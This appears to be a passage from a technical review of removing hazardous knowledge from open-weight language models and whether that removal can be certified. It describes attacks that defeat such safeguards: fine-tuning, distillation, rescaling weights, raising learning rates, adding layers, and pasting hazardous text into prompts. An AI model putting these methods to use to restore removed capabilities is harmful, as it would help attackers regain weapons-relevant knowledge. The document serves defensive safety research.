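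A claim that restoring a capability costs as much as training from scratch still holds if training from scratch is counted among the attacks, because counting it does not lower the cost of restoration.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their own defence would do little against such attackers. They distinguish a "safety regime", where the concern is accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. Even a defence that takes a substantial training budget to overcome, they write, deters only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that is developing weapons. It could still help a company avoid accidentally weakening a model's safeguards when fine-tuning it for customer service.

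### Leaving out those who copy the model

Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers with enough resources to distil the model by training another model to imitate its outputs. This exclusion is harder to justify because the attacker can start from a capable open model instead of random weights, which should take far fewer resources than training from scratch. Kaunismaa and colleagues did something similar when they trained open models on a safeguarded model's answers.

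Whether a removal claim still holds after distillation depends on how the developer removed the capability. The defence in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* slows training but leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged. A second model trained on those outputs could acquire the same general skills without the defence, and the attacker could then fine-tune that model. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't address this weakness.

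Distillation can get around a defence that only obstructs training, but it shouldn't restore hazardous knowledge that is absent from all of the first model's outputs, because the second model has nothing hazardous to copy. This fits what Lee and colleagues found with Korean.

### Leaving out everything except supervised fine-tuning

Most attack studies use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the output the attacker wants. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and direct editing of the model. Casper and colleagues add pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging two models, and quantization (storing the weights less precisely). All of these can weaken a model's safeguards, but researchers have not yet tried them as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

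Anyone with the weights can use these methods, so a claim tested only against fine-tuning may overstate how hard the capability is to restore. Proud and Fram have some evidence that resistance to one method doesn't always carry over to another. They trained three models to keep refusing after an attacker edits out the internal signal that triggers refusal. After such an edit, the three still refused 89% to nearly 100% of the time, while ordinary refusal-trained models never did. But eight steps of fine-tuning, the fewest they tried, reduced refusals to 20% or less in both groups. They tested refusal, which is easier to undo than removal should be.

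Other attacks can also be harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by adjusting the models' internal activity until they answered 32 practice questions correctly. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that it taught the models how to take the test rather than teaching them biology.

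Some of these methods are less of a threat if the capability is truly gone. Pruning can expose hidden knowledge but can hardly supply knowledge that is missing. Merging can import the missing knowledge, but only if the attacker already has another model with the capability. Reinforcement learning is the more serious omission, because it needs a way to score attempts instead of a collection of good answers. An attacker who is short of data might use it where a computer can check success, as with many programming tasks. This would be much harder where checking an answer takes a laboratory experiment.

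### One team can restore a capability for everyone

Concordia AI and Z.AI sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They run the model with existing software and rely on published tricks for getting around its safeguards.
- Skilled developers have a single machine of the kind used for AI work, and use public tools for fine-tuning and editing.
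- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model, edit it and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

Setting a separate budget for each tier isn't enough to support a claim of protection against the lower ones. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that ordinary users don't have to make difficult changes themselves if a team in one of the top two tiers strips the safeguards and publishes the result. They conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning.

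The same reasoning applies to restoration cost. With R as the restoration cost, let B be the largest budget of anyone who is willing both to restore the capability and to share the restored model. The removal protects the public only if

R > B

Suppose restoring virology knowledge to a model it was removed from costs $20,000. A hobbyist with $500 can't pay for that, but can download the restored model if someone else pays and shares it. A thousand hobbyists could also split the cost at $20 each. The typical user's budget is therefore a poor predictor of whether typical users will end up with the capability.

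A fine-tuning service is also safer than publishing the weights because a customer who restores a capability through the service can't pass on the weights. The next attacker also has to pay for fine-tuning and risk being caught.

People already republish altered models on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and that hosting platforms can struggle to find and remove models that break the platforms' rules. Modified image generators are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

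These cases don't show that someone would do the same with restored virology knowledge. Many people want a model that refuses less, often for harmless reasons, and far fewer want one that helps with biological weapons. A state weapons program would probably keep its restored model private. B, which nobody has measured, may therefore be much smaller than the richest attacker's budget.

The person who shares the model may have good intentions. A university group might fine-tune a scrubbed model on virology papers to help with vaccine research and publish it so that others can check the work. Much of the knowledge a developer wants to remove also has legitimate uses, so B has to include the budgets of well-meaning researchers.

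Another objection is that most people can't run the largest models. Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors. This limits the risk only while hardware is a barrier, and a team that restores the model could also host it and let others send it questions. Models small enough to run on a home computer don't have this protection.

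### Hazardous text in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model at all. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a user can put the missing knowledge into the prompt, and that the model will then behave as though it had never forgotten it:

unlearned model's answer to (added text + question) ≈ original model's answer to (question)

They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, and that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the developer then perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but then the model would also lose the concept of a zebra.

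This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it applies even to a model that never saw the removed material, which is the best any unlearning method can achieve. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs, which they can enforce only for a closed model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts who hadn't seen the abstract and trivial for those who had. The filtered models could use the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did poorly even when given the abstract containing the answer. No defence held when the researchers fine-tuned the model before giving it the abstract.

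On this test, restoring the capability in the filtered models took one abstract and no training. A developer could truthfully report that a model withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning while an ordinary user got the same answers by pasting in a page of text.

How much this helps an attacker is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person could use the same tool without the model. Their questions only required finding an answer in a short passage, which is much easier than choosing among dozens of papers and spotting what those papers leave out. Casper and colleagues point out that experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, removing virology knowledge would still make a model with a search engine less useful to an attacker. They know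 of no direct test of this in large models.

### The model alone, or the model with its tools?

A definition of removal could be about the weights alone or about everything the user connects to them. Proud and Fram have a definition that could be stretched to cover both. They require that

highest score over all permitted attacks and question formats ≤ a set limit

while the model keeps its other abilities within a stated margin. Adding "with a relevant paper in the prompt" to the list of formats would bring supplied knowledge into the definition. But almost any model that reads well would then fail, including one that had never seen any virology. The result would also change whenever someone published a new paper or built a better search engine, even if the weights stayed the same.

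It therefore makes more sense to define removal for the model alone, without tools, and to say so in the claim. If a developer wants to compare the resources needed to restore the capability when the model has tools, the baseline model should have the same tools. A model that had the knowledge removed and one that was never exposed to it might both answer every question when given a relevant paper. That would show that both models can read, not that the removal failed.

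A claim that the public is safe requires testing the model with tools, because real attackers have search engines. The result should be compared with what people can do using the same tools with other available models, or with no model at all. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in separating hazardous knowledge from the weights, because a developer could keep that knowledge in a database that only trusted users can access.

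The table compares the attackers that each proposal or test assumes. Only O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt.

| Proposal or test | Access | Attacker's data | Attacker's compute | Attackers or methods left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Full weights | A limited number of harmful examples | A fixed number of fine-tuning procedures to try | Stronger fine-tuning methods; resetting parts of the network |
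| *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* | Full weights or a fine-tuning service | Plenty of harmful examples | Less than training from scratch | Those who can train from scratch; reinforcement learning; model editing |
| Deng and colleagues | Full weights | Examples of the forbidden task | A fixed amount of training | Methods other than fine-tuning and training from scratch |
| Deeb and Roger | Full weights | Some of the removed facts, but not those in the test | Unlimited in the definition; up to six passes through 628 questions in the main test | Those who find the tested facts elsewhere |
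| Shah and colleagues | Any, though they value partial suppression mainly for closed models | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Zheng and colleagues | The model's features, held fixed | Examples of the harmful task | Measured by training speed, with no set limit | Anyone who retrains or ignores the features |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Full weights | 305 million tokens over two passes; in a separate test, a passage containing the answer | About 10,000 steps | Those with larger training budgets |
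| Rosati and colleagues, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* | Full weights | Harmful examples, with no set limit | Less than training from scratch | Those who can train from scratch or distil the model |
| Proud and Fram | Full weights | Within a stated budget | Within a stated budget | Those who can train from scratch; methods other than fine-tuning and editing out refusal |

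## What a certificate would have to prove

Every successful attack sets an upper limit on what it costs to restore a capability. If one team restores virology to a scrubbed model for $26, the restoration cost is at most $26, and later attacks can only lower that figure. A removal claim needs a limit in the other direction, a number B such that

B ≤ cost of every attack in the family

A certificate is a proof that some value of B meets this condition. Failed attacks can't prove this, because an attack family usually contains more combinations of data, settings and training methods than anyone could try.

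Only the released model needs a proof, though. To show that R ≥ r × L, a developer needs a lower limit on the restoration cost R and an upper limit on the learning cost L, and one successful training run on the baseline model gives the second. If the baseline reaches the pass mark in 1,000 steps, a certificate that the released model needs at least 900 steps proves that r is at least 0.9.

It is hard to prove that an attack needs some minimum amount of computation, because the proof has to rule out methods nobody has thought of yet. A certificate could instead show that the released model is so similar to a retrained one that any attack works about equally well on both. It could also restrict the attack family to methods whose progress can be analysed mathematically, such as gradient descent.

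### Statistical closeness to a retrained model

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proposed the best-known guarantee based on similarity. They wanted to delete a person's record from a trained model without retraining it. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so the same procedure can produce many different models. Removal is certified with parameters ε and δ if, for every set T of possible models,

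P(released model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. This is the standard of statistical closeness that Yoon and colleagues discuss.

Guo and colleagues wanted to stop attackers from extracting information about the deleted record. The same bound limits an attacker's chance of restoring a capability, because T can be the set of models on which a given attack succeeds. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, an attack that works on 2% of retrained models has at most about a 2.2% chance (e^0.1 × 0.02 + 0.00001) of working on the released model.

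T can also be the set of models that at least one attack in the family can restore for less than some budget b. With R as the restoration cost, this gives

P(R of released model < b) ≤ e^ε × P(R of retrained model < b) + δ

for every b, whether b counts dollars, tokens or training steps. One proof therefore covers all budgets and all attacks, including attacks that nobody has invented. The attacker may even have the deleted record. The bound doesn't cover an attacker with inside information about the original training run, such as a copy of the model before the removal, but that attacker already has the capability.

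A certificate would have to prove more than that the model's weights are close to those of a model retrained without the removed data. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model with a separate weight for each training record, which is zero unless that record was in the training data. If a removal method shrinks one of these weights almost to zero, the model's weights are very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who inspects them can still tell that the record was there, because its weight isn't exactly zero.

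### How the proof works for simple models

Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the inputs. With a penalty on large weights, the loss of such a model is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and training finds that point. Deleting a record moves it slightly. The method has three parts:

1. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss to jump from the old lowest point to approximately the new one.
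2. It calculates a limit on the slope that remains after the jump. At the exact new lowest point the slope would be zero, so any remaining slope could reveal something about the deleted record.
3. It hides this remainder behind random noise, which the developer must have added to the loss during the original training.

For logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no classification, the remaining slope is at most

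1 / (λ² × (n − 1))

where n is the number of training records, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the inputs have length at most 1. With 100,001 records and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.1. With λ = 0.001, it is 10. If the noise follows a bell curve, getting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 takes a standard deviation about 49 times this limit. Too much noise makes the model less accurate, so the guarantee is most practical when the remaining slope is tiny. Guo and colleagues also derive a tighter limit that depends on the actual data.

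Developers can avoid the approximation in two ways. Retraining without the record meets the definition with ε = 0, but it can take a lot of compute. Training with differential privacy makes removal unnecessary, because it adds enough noise that no single record has much influence. However, Guo and colleagues note that most models trained this way lose a lot of accuracy.

### Why certified data removal isn't certified capability removal

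As with legal unlearning, the guarantee applies to training records, and the model may still learn the capability from the remaining data. The proof also gets weaker as more records are deleted. When a developer deletes them one after another, the worst-case remaining slope grows in proportion to their number, so removing 1,000 virology papers could take 1,000 times as much noise as removing one.

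If the retrained model is easy to teach, the released model is too. If an attack costing $100 works on 90% of retrained models, a certificate with the same ε and δ proves that it works on the released model at least 81% of the time. A perfectly filtered model never saw the deleted records, so it meets the definition with ε and δ both zero. Yet the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found filtering of protein models effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, undoing such filtering cost at most about $80 in computing. To show that a certified model is safe, a developer would still have to prove that the retrained model is hard to teach.

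Large networks pose a further problem because their loss has many low points, and training can end at any of them. The jump to the new lowest point also becomes impractical, since it uses a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, that table would have about 4.7 × 10^19 entries. Researchers have extended the method to neural networks in an approach called certified deep unlearning, but its guarantee requires a restricted form of training.

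### A game of telling two models apart

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, replace the probability bound with a game borrowed from cryptography. They call their standard computational unlearning. The game has two players, a challenger and an adversary:

1. The adversary chooses a dataset. The challenger trains a model on it and hands over the model, along with the training and unlearning algorithms.
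2. The adversary chooses which records the model should forget.
3. The challenger unlearns those records, and also trains a new model without them.
4. The adversary receives both models in random order and guesses which is which.

In the stricter version the adversary gets both sets of weights, and in the weaker one it can only query the models. An unlearning method passes if no adversary with feasible computing power can do noticeably better than a coin flip. The precise condition is that the adversary's advantage must shrink faster than any power of 1/λ as a security parameter λ grows. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty above.)

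Passing the stricter game would limit restoration attacks too, because an adversary could use one to make its guess. It runs the same attack on both models and, if only one recovers the capability, guesses that this is the unlearned one. If both recover or neither does, it flips a coin. Its chance of winning is

1/2 + (p − q) / 2

where p is the attack's success rate on the unlearned model and q its success rate on the retrained one. If p is 60% and q is 20%, the adversary wins 70% of the time, and the method fails. A method that passes can't leave the capability noticeably easier to restore than it is to teach to the retrained model, at least for attackers with feasible computing power.

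Brimhall and colleagues prove several results about which methods can pass:

- Nearest-neighbor models pass easily. They store their training examples and classify new ones by looking up the most similar, so deleting an example leaves exactly the model that retraining would give.
- When training involves chance, an unlearning method without any randomness of its own always fails. The adversary has the original model, so it can run the method itself and see which of the two models matches. This rules out the method of Guo and colleagues, whose noise enters during training, and certified deep unlearning.
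- When training involves no chance, a method passes only if it produces exactly the retrained model, because the adversary can retrain the model and compare.
- Adding differential-privacy noise only to a model's answers can pass, but it makes the model useless. The unlearning step here just reuses the original model with fresh noise. The adversary may ask it to forget the whole dataset, so its answers have to look like those of an untrained model.

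The last result doesn't cover differential privacy applied during training, which might preserve more of the model's usefulness.

They also played the game with small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Across four unlearning methods and a range of forget sets, with 128 trials for each setting, the adversary was right more than 60% of the time. When the model had to forget an entire class, the adversary was always right. It also identified every model treated with certified deep unlearning, at all five noise levels. One of its methods compared each model's answers with the original model's, because the unlearned models usually stayed closer to the original than the retrained ones did.

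The certificates' bound doesn't apply to an adversary who has the original model, so these defeats don't disprove the certificates. Brimhall and colleagues suggest that certified removal with a sufficiently tight bound might be a good alternative when the adversary lacks that model. That case is more relevant to capability removal, because someone with the original model already has the capability.

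The game is also stricter than capability removal requires. A scrubbed model might contain some harmless trace of the scrubbing that distinguishes it from the retrained model without making virology any easier to relearn. Losing the game is therefore weak evidence that the capability is easy to restore, but winning it would be strong evidence that the released model is no easier to teach than the retrained one. Brimhall and colleagues leave it to future work to build a general-purpose method that wins the game and keeps the model useful.

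### Counting updates to a target

A certificate could instead prove a limit on the attack's speed, without comparing the released model to another one. Rosati and colleagues define such a certificate in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance*. They define an attack by which weights the attacker trains, the training method, the rule for choosing the size of each update, and how the attacker samples data. The attack's hitting time is the number of updates it takes for the expected loss on the attack data to fall to a stated target, or infinity if the loss never reaches it.

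The developer measures some property γ of the released weights, such as how much information they contain about the harmful data. A certificate is then a formula B that turns this measurement into a number of updates, with

B(γ) ≤ hitting time of every attack in the family

for every model and attack dataset in a stated class. If the family contains only one attack, the certificate is "attack-relative". A certificate of one update says nothing, because any model that starts above the target needs at least one.

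Unlike certified data removal, this definition concerns the harmful task itself and gives an absolute number of steps, so a model that is easy to teach the task can't get a certificate for a large number of steps. But the definition counts only the updates made after any preparation of the weights, so a developer who wants to certify the total effort of restoring the capability has to add the preparation separately.

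An attack can count as a failure when judged by expected loss even if it sometimes works. Suppose one run in ten brings the loss down to 0 and the other nine leave it at 1. The average is 0.9, so the attack misses a target of 0.5, but an attacker who runs it 20 times will probably get a working model. A certificate that covers attackers who can retry would have to limit each run's chance of success as well as the average loss.

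### Why a lack of information can't guarantee slow recovery

Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a developer has fully removed an answer when the weights carry no information about it. Rosati and colleagues prove that meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that an attacker would need a lot of training to restore the answer.

Part of the argument uses function-preserving rescaling. A model that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, outputs abx. Multiplying a by α and dividing b by α leaves every output the same. The rescaling is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information. But it changes how the model learns, because the size of an update to each weight depends on the other weight. After the rescaling, an update to b has α² times as much effect as before, and an update to a has 1/α² times as much. With α = 8, these factors are 64 and 1/64. The attention layers in ordinary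 language models allow the same kind of rescaling.

A certificate based only on information must give the same number to every rescaled version of a model, so that number can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest version. The scrubbed BERT-tiny took 280 updates to recover before rescaling and 25 after, so its number could be at most 25. Such a certificate might still be useful if every version of a model were slow to recover, but Rosati and colleagues show that this doesn't hold in general, using a tiny example in which a model with zero information recovers in one update.

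In this example the input x is either −1 or +1, each equally likely, and the harmful task is to output x itself. The model's output is ax, and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0, so it reveals nothing about the right answer. Since x² = 1, the loss is

½ × (ax − x)² = ½ × (a − 1)²

At a = 0 the loss is ½ and its slope is a − 1 = −1. Gradient descent subtracts the step size times the slope, so with a step size of 1,

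new a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The model now outputs x every time, and the loss is zero. The example also applies to data filtering, where the weight a can be 0 because the model never trained on the harmful task. The weights then contain no information about the harmful data either. A separate weight, which the attack doesn't change, can handle a useful task. So if the attack family includes this kind of gradient descent, no certificate based only on zero information can prove that restoring the capability takes more than one update.

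The converse also fails, because a model can contain all the information and still recover slowly. Rosati and colleagues show this with a single weight that starts at 0 and trains on one harmful example, with label +1 or −1, and many harmless examples that pull it back towards 0. Suppose there are 100 examples, each update closes a tenth of the gap to the current label, and the harmful example comes first. The weight ends up about 0.000003 away from 0, and its sign still matches the harmful label. But by their formula, fine-tuning at the same rate takes 19 updates to bring the loss from about 0.5 to 0.01, the same number as for a weight that was never trained on the harmful example. An attacker who reads the sign needs no training, so a full attack family has to include more than gradient descent.

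The researchers also tested Pythia-160M, a small language model but larger than their previous one. They kept its body fixed and trained only one layer on top of it to sort news articles. The released layer was all zeros, so it held no information and the model produced the same output for every article. In the fastest setup, the median run passed 70% accuracy at the first check, after one update. When the researchers scaled the layer's input down to 2%, the median run took 306 updates to pass 70%, and at 1.5% no run did so within 500.

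A larger learning rate exactly cancels this apparently strong protection. At 2%, the training signal falls to 0.02² = 0.0004 of its original strength, so multiplying the learning rate by 2,500 reproduces the original training run. A certificate that assumed a fixed learning rate would hold only for attackers who keep to that rate.

Rosati and colleagues' result limits what developers can certify from information alone. They say unlearning and filtering may still be useful, since either can slow an attack in practice. The result also doesn't affect guarantees about what someone can read out of a model without training it.

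What is missing is a limit on how fast an attack can make progress. If no allowed update can lower the loss by more than c, from any weights the attack can reach, then

hitting time ≥ (starting loss − target loss) / c

If no update can lower the loss by more than c = 0.0001, an attack that starts at a loss of 2 and aims for 0.5 needs at least 15,000 updates. Proving such a limit for a real network is very hard, because it has to hold throughout training, while the attack changes the model's features and with them the speed of learning. Rosati and colleagues instead prove a minimum speed, showing that under certain conditions recovery takes at most a certain number of updates, which helps attackers rather than defenders.

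### Slowing an attack with curvature

Rosati and colleagues tried to control the speed of attacks in an earlier paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Their approach relies on a sharply curved loss, which forces the attacker to take small steps. For a single weight w with loss ½cw², an update with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηc). If η is larger than 2/c, each update overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. With c = 1,000,000, the learning rate has to stay below 0.000002. If the harmful skill depends on another weight with a curvature of only 1, that weight's error then takes about 350,000 updates to halve.

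Their defence, SpecDef, deliberately creates this kind of curvature. A layer's weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the stretch factors are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest ones in a few layers by a factor α, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. The paper proves a lower bound on the sharpest curvature of the loss, and this bound grows with these singular values.

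With α = 10,000, training an unlearned version of Llama with eight billion parameters broke down at all five learning rates tested. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most about one percentage point, even with α at one billion. The defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which the paper lists as a limitation.

The paper says that SpecDef provably slows training when nobody is trying to get around it, but this isn't quite a hitting-time certificate because, as with the condition number, the formulas give a number of steps that guarantees success, and a particular attack could succeed sooner. No method that uses only slopes can guarantee success in fewer steps across the whole class of problems, but the hardest problem sets that limit, and harmful fine-tuning may be an easier one. In fact, the researchers found that modest values of α could speed training up, because they also make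 the slopes larger.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the speed of harmful fine-tuning depends on both the curvature and the steepness of the loss, so an attack on a curvature-based defence can still make fast progress if the loss is steep near the released weights. Their own defence uses a plateau, where the harmful loss is almost flat, and it made harmful fine-tuning harder in their experiments. But Rosati and colleagues point out that simply flattening the loss allows larger learning rates. A certificate would therefore have to account for both steepness and curvature at every learning rate the attacker could use.

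### The attacker can undo the slowdown with a larger model

The main theorem in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* concerns attackers who know about the defence. Let M be the largest singular value in any of a network's n layers. For any whole number k, the attacker can build an equivalent network in which

largest singular value ≤ M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. For a network of 32 layers with M = 1,000,000, this gives:

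| k | Largest singular value | Extra layers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 3 | 100 | 64 |
| 6 | 10 | 160 |

The attacker's work grows linearly with k, but k only has to grow with the logarithm of M. If the defender raises M a thousandfold to one billion, the attacker can still reduce it to 10 with k = 9, which takes at most 256 extra layers instead of 160. Although the defender can raise M with almost no effort, each increase adds relatively little work for the attacker.

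The experiments roughly match this. SpecDef more than doubled the size of a language model with 360 million parameters. To overcome the defence, an attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger when α was 100,000 and about ten times larger when α was 10 million. Raising α a hundredfold therefore made the attacker's model only about two and a half times larger.

The theorem limits singular values, not the number of training steps. The evidence that training becomes fast again comes from experiments, which used fairly small models or protected only one layer of a larger one. The researchers also prove that, under standard assumptions about the data and the network, a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. They conclude that controlling the speed of convergence can't provide security guarantees for open-weight models. That seems right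 for defences that work through curvature, but it doesn't apply to a model that learns slowly because it lacks knowledge.

They considered two other ways to slow gradient descent and found neither promising. A developer could trap the model at a poor local minimum of the loss, but such points seem to be rare in deep networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to training. Or the developer could move the weights far from any that perform the harmful task, but pretrained weights are usually close to good solutions for many tasks, and methods that try to increase the distance have worked poorly. For real security, they suggest exploring encryption that restricts what users can compute with the weights, or hardware that verifies what software is running. Either would take away some of the freedom users get from having the full weights.

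The group has since followed this with *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). Judging by its title, the paper describes a way to slow training on particular kinds of data, which would address the problem that SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning. A "finite-sample" guarantee normally holds even though the developer has only a limited number of examples. Rosati and colleagues describe the convergence guarantees in this paper and in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* as holding "under specified attack assumptions", so they apply only to attackers who meet those assumptions. To protect published weights, the assumptions would have to allow for attackers who rescale the weights, change the learning rate or enlarge the network, since all three take little compute.

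## How far existing removal methods meet the standard

No certificate yet covers a large language model whose weights an attacker can change freely, so the evidence for every removal method comes from testing it with attacks. Many researchers also haven't measured the cost of teaching the capability to a model that never had it, so they can't compare that with the cost of restoring it after removal.

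### TAR and its 26 attacks

In 2024, a handful of fine-tuning steps could undo most safeguards in open-weight language models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build one that would withstand hundreds of steps. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has gone through ordinary unlearning and then trains it against a simulated attack 750 times. Each time, the simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, and the algorithm adjusts the pre-attack weights to make that attack less effective. It also trains the model on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

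Henderson and colleagues' task blocking is similar, but it tries to make the simulated attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this with a language model, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. They had more success when the goal was to leave the model as uncertain as possible about the next token after the attack. Eventually, the simulated attacker made no progress at any point in the 64 steps.

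The table gives accuracy in percent for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The scores after attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The last column gives accuracy on a broad exam, excluding the questions related to each subject.

| WMDP subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
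| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

TAR resisted attacks far better than RMU, though it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and an average score can hide that attack. If 20 attacks had left the biology score at 28% and the other six had raised it to 59%, the average would still have been about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable at some learning rates and against attackers who trained small additions to the model instead of all its weights.

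The exam-question attack in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* needed much less training. It got a TAR model past 60% in biology with 66 updates, or about 40,000 tokens of text.

Nobody has a version of Llama 3 trained without the biology data, so TAR's ratio r is unknown. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* model took 126 updates in the same test, and using it as the reference would put r at about a half. This is only weak evidence, because the two models differ in much more than their exposure to biology.

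### Searching for the attack that works

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for the worst case. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each combination, they kept the setting that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general exam by more than a tenth.

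The limit is there because some attacks produced models that complied with every request but could answer few questions correctly. Without it, the most "harmful" version of one eight-billion-parameter model scored 18% on the general exam, down from 59%.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 with published defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general exam, compared with 45% for the original. Some of that drop came from ignoring the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

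The team also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied them to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9% and still failed to prevent most of the harm.

Some defences did much better against a weaker attacker, who could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attacker, it cut one model's post-attack harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every defence they tuned. A developer who tested only against the weaker attacker could therefore truthfully report a large reduction in harmfulness.

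These experiments measured whether a model refuses, so they aren't direct evidence about removal. A model can lose its refusals in a few fine-tuning steps and still lack knowledge of virology. But the experiments show how much a safeguard's apparent strength depends on who attacks it. Hossain and colleagues cite a similar finding from a review by Casper and colleagues. Papers proposing defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers run the attacks, the best defences last only several hundred.

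### Smaller edits and blocked learning

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) presents LOCUS, a method meant to suppress a capability while changing as little of the model as possible. LOCUS finds the components that affect the answer by pairing each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapping the model's internal activity between them. In those components, it removes the patterns of activity that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones, except those that ordinary tasks also use. It then trains a small set of weights to suppress what is left.

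On an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, LOCUS lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. A method that trained the whole model to do badly on hazardous text lowered the score to 39.8% and kept 87.4% of general performance. LOCUS is therefore quite precise, but 38.9% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that gap could come from shortcuts, such as choosing the longest answer, and some from surviving knowledge.

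Das and Roy compared how quickly the capability returned by starting each method's model at a score of about 40% and fine-tuning it briefly on the hazardous subject. The LOCUS model recovered more slowly than the alternatives that recovered most strongly, but its score still rose substantially. They describe this as "delayed rather than prevented recovery". They had no comparison model that had never been exposed to the subject, so the delay can't be converted into a ratio.

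The recovery may have happened partly because the capability is spread across many components. In the Qwen3 model, the most important fifth of the components accounted for about 58% of the measured effect, and many others each contributed a little. When LOCUS changed 5% of the weights instead of 1%, the WMDP score fell only from 41.2% to 38.8%, while the share of general performance the model kept fell from 96.1% to 91.8%. An attacker who fine-tunes the whole model can probably rebuild the capability from parts that LOCUS left unchanged.

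Gradient sealing is meant to block learning in advance. If it worked, r could exceed 1 when measured against a never-exposed model. But a sealed model would have to withstand rescaling, higher learning rates and added layers, and a test using only ordinary fine-tuning would not cover rescaling or added layers.

### What *Deep Ignorance* achieved

Data filtering has produced the best results so far in a language model of practical size. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked knowledge of hazardous biology but had lost no general ability.

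Shilov and colleagues put the filter's precision at 44% and its recall at 98%, so it caught nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. If those rates held for the whole training set, about 21 billion of the roughly 47 billion tokens it removed were hazardous, and it missed about 400 million, more than the 305 million tokens in the largest attack. The filtered model therefore only approximates a never-exposed model, although the documents the filter missed were probably less useful than the papers an attacker would choose.

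A University of Oxford announcement says that the filtered model resisted training on up to 25,000 papers in fields such as virology, and that filtering was more than ten times as effective as earlier methods. This is an advance because an attacker needed far more relevant text to make progress.

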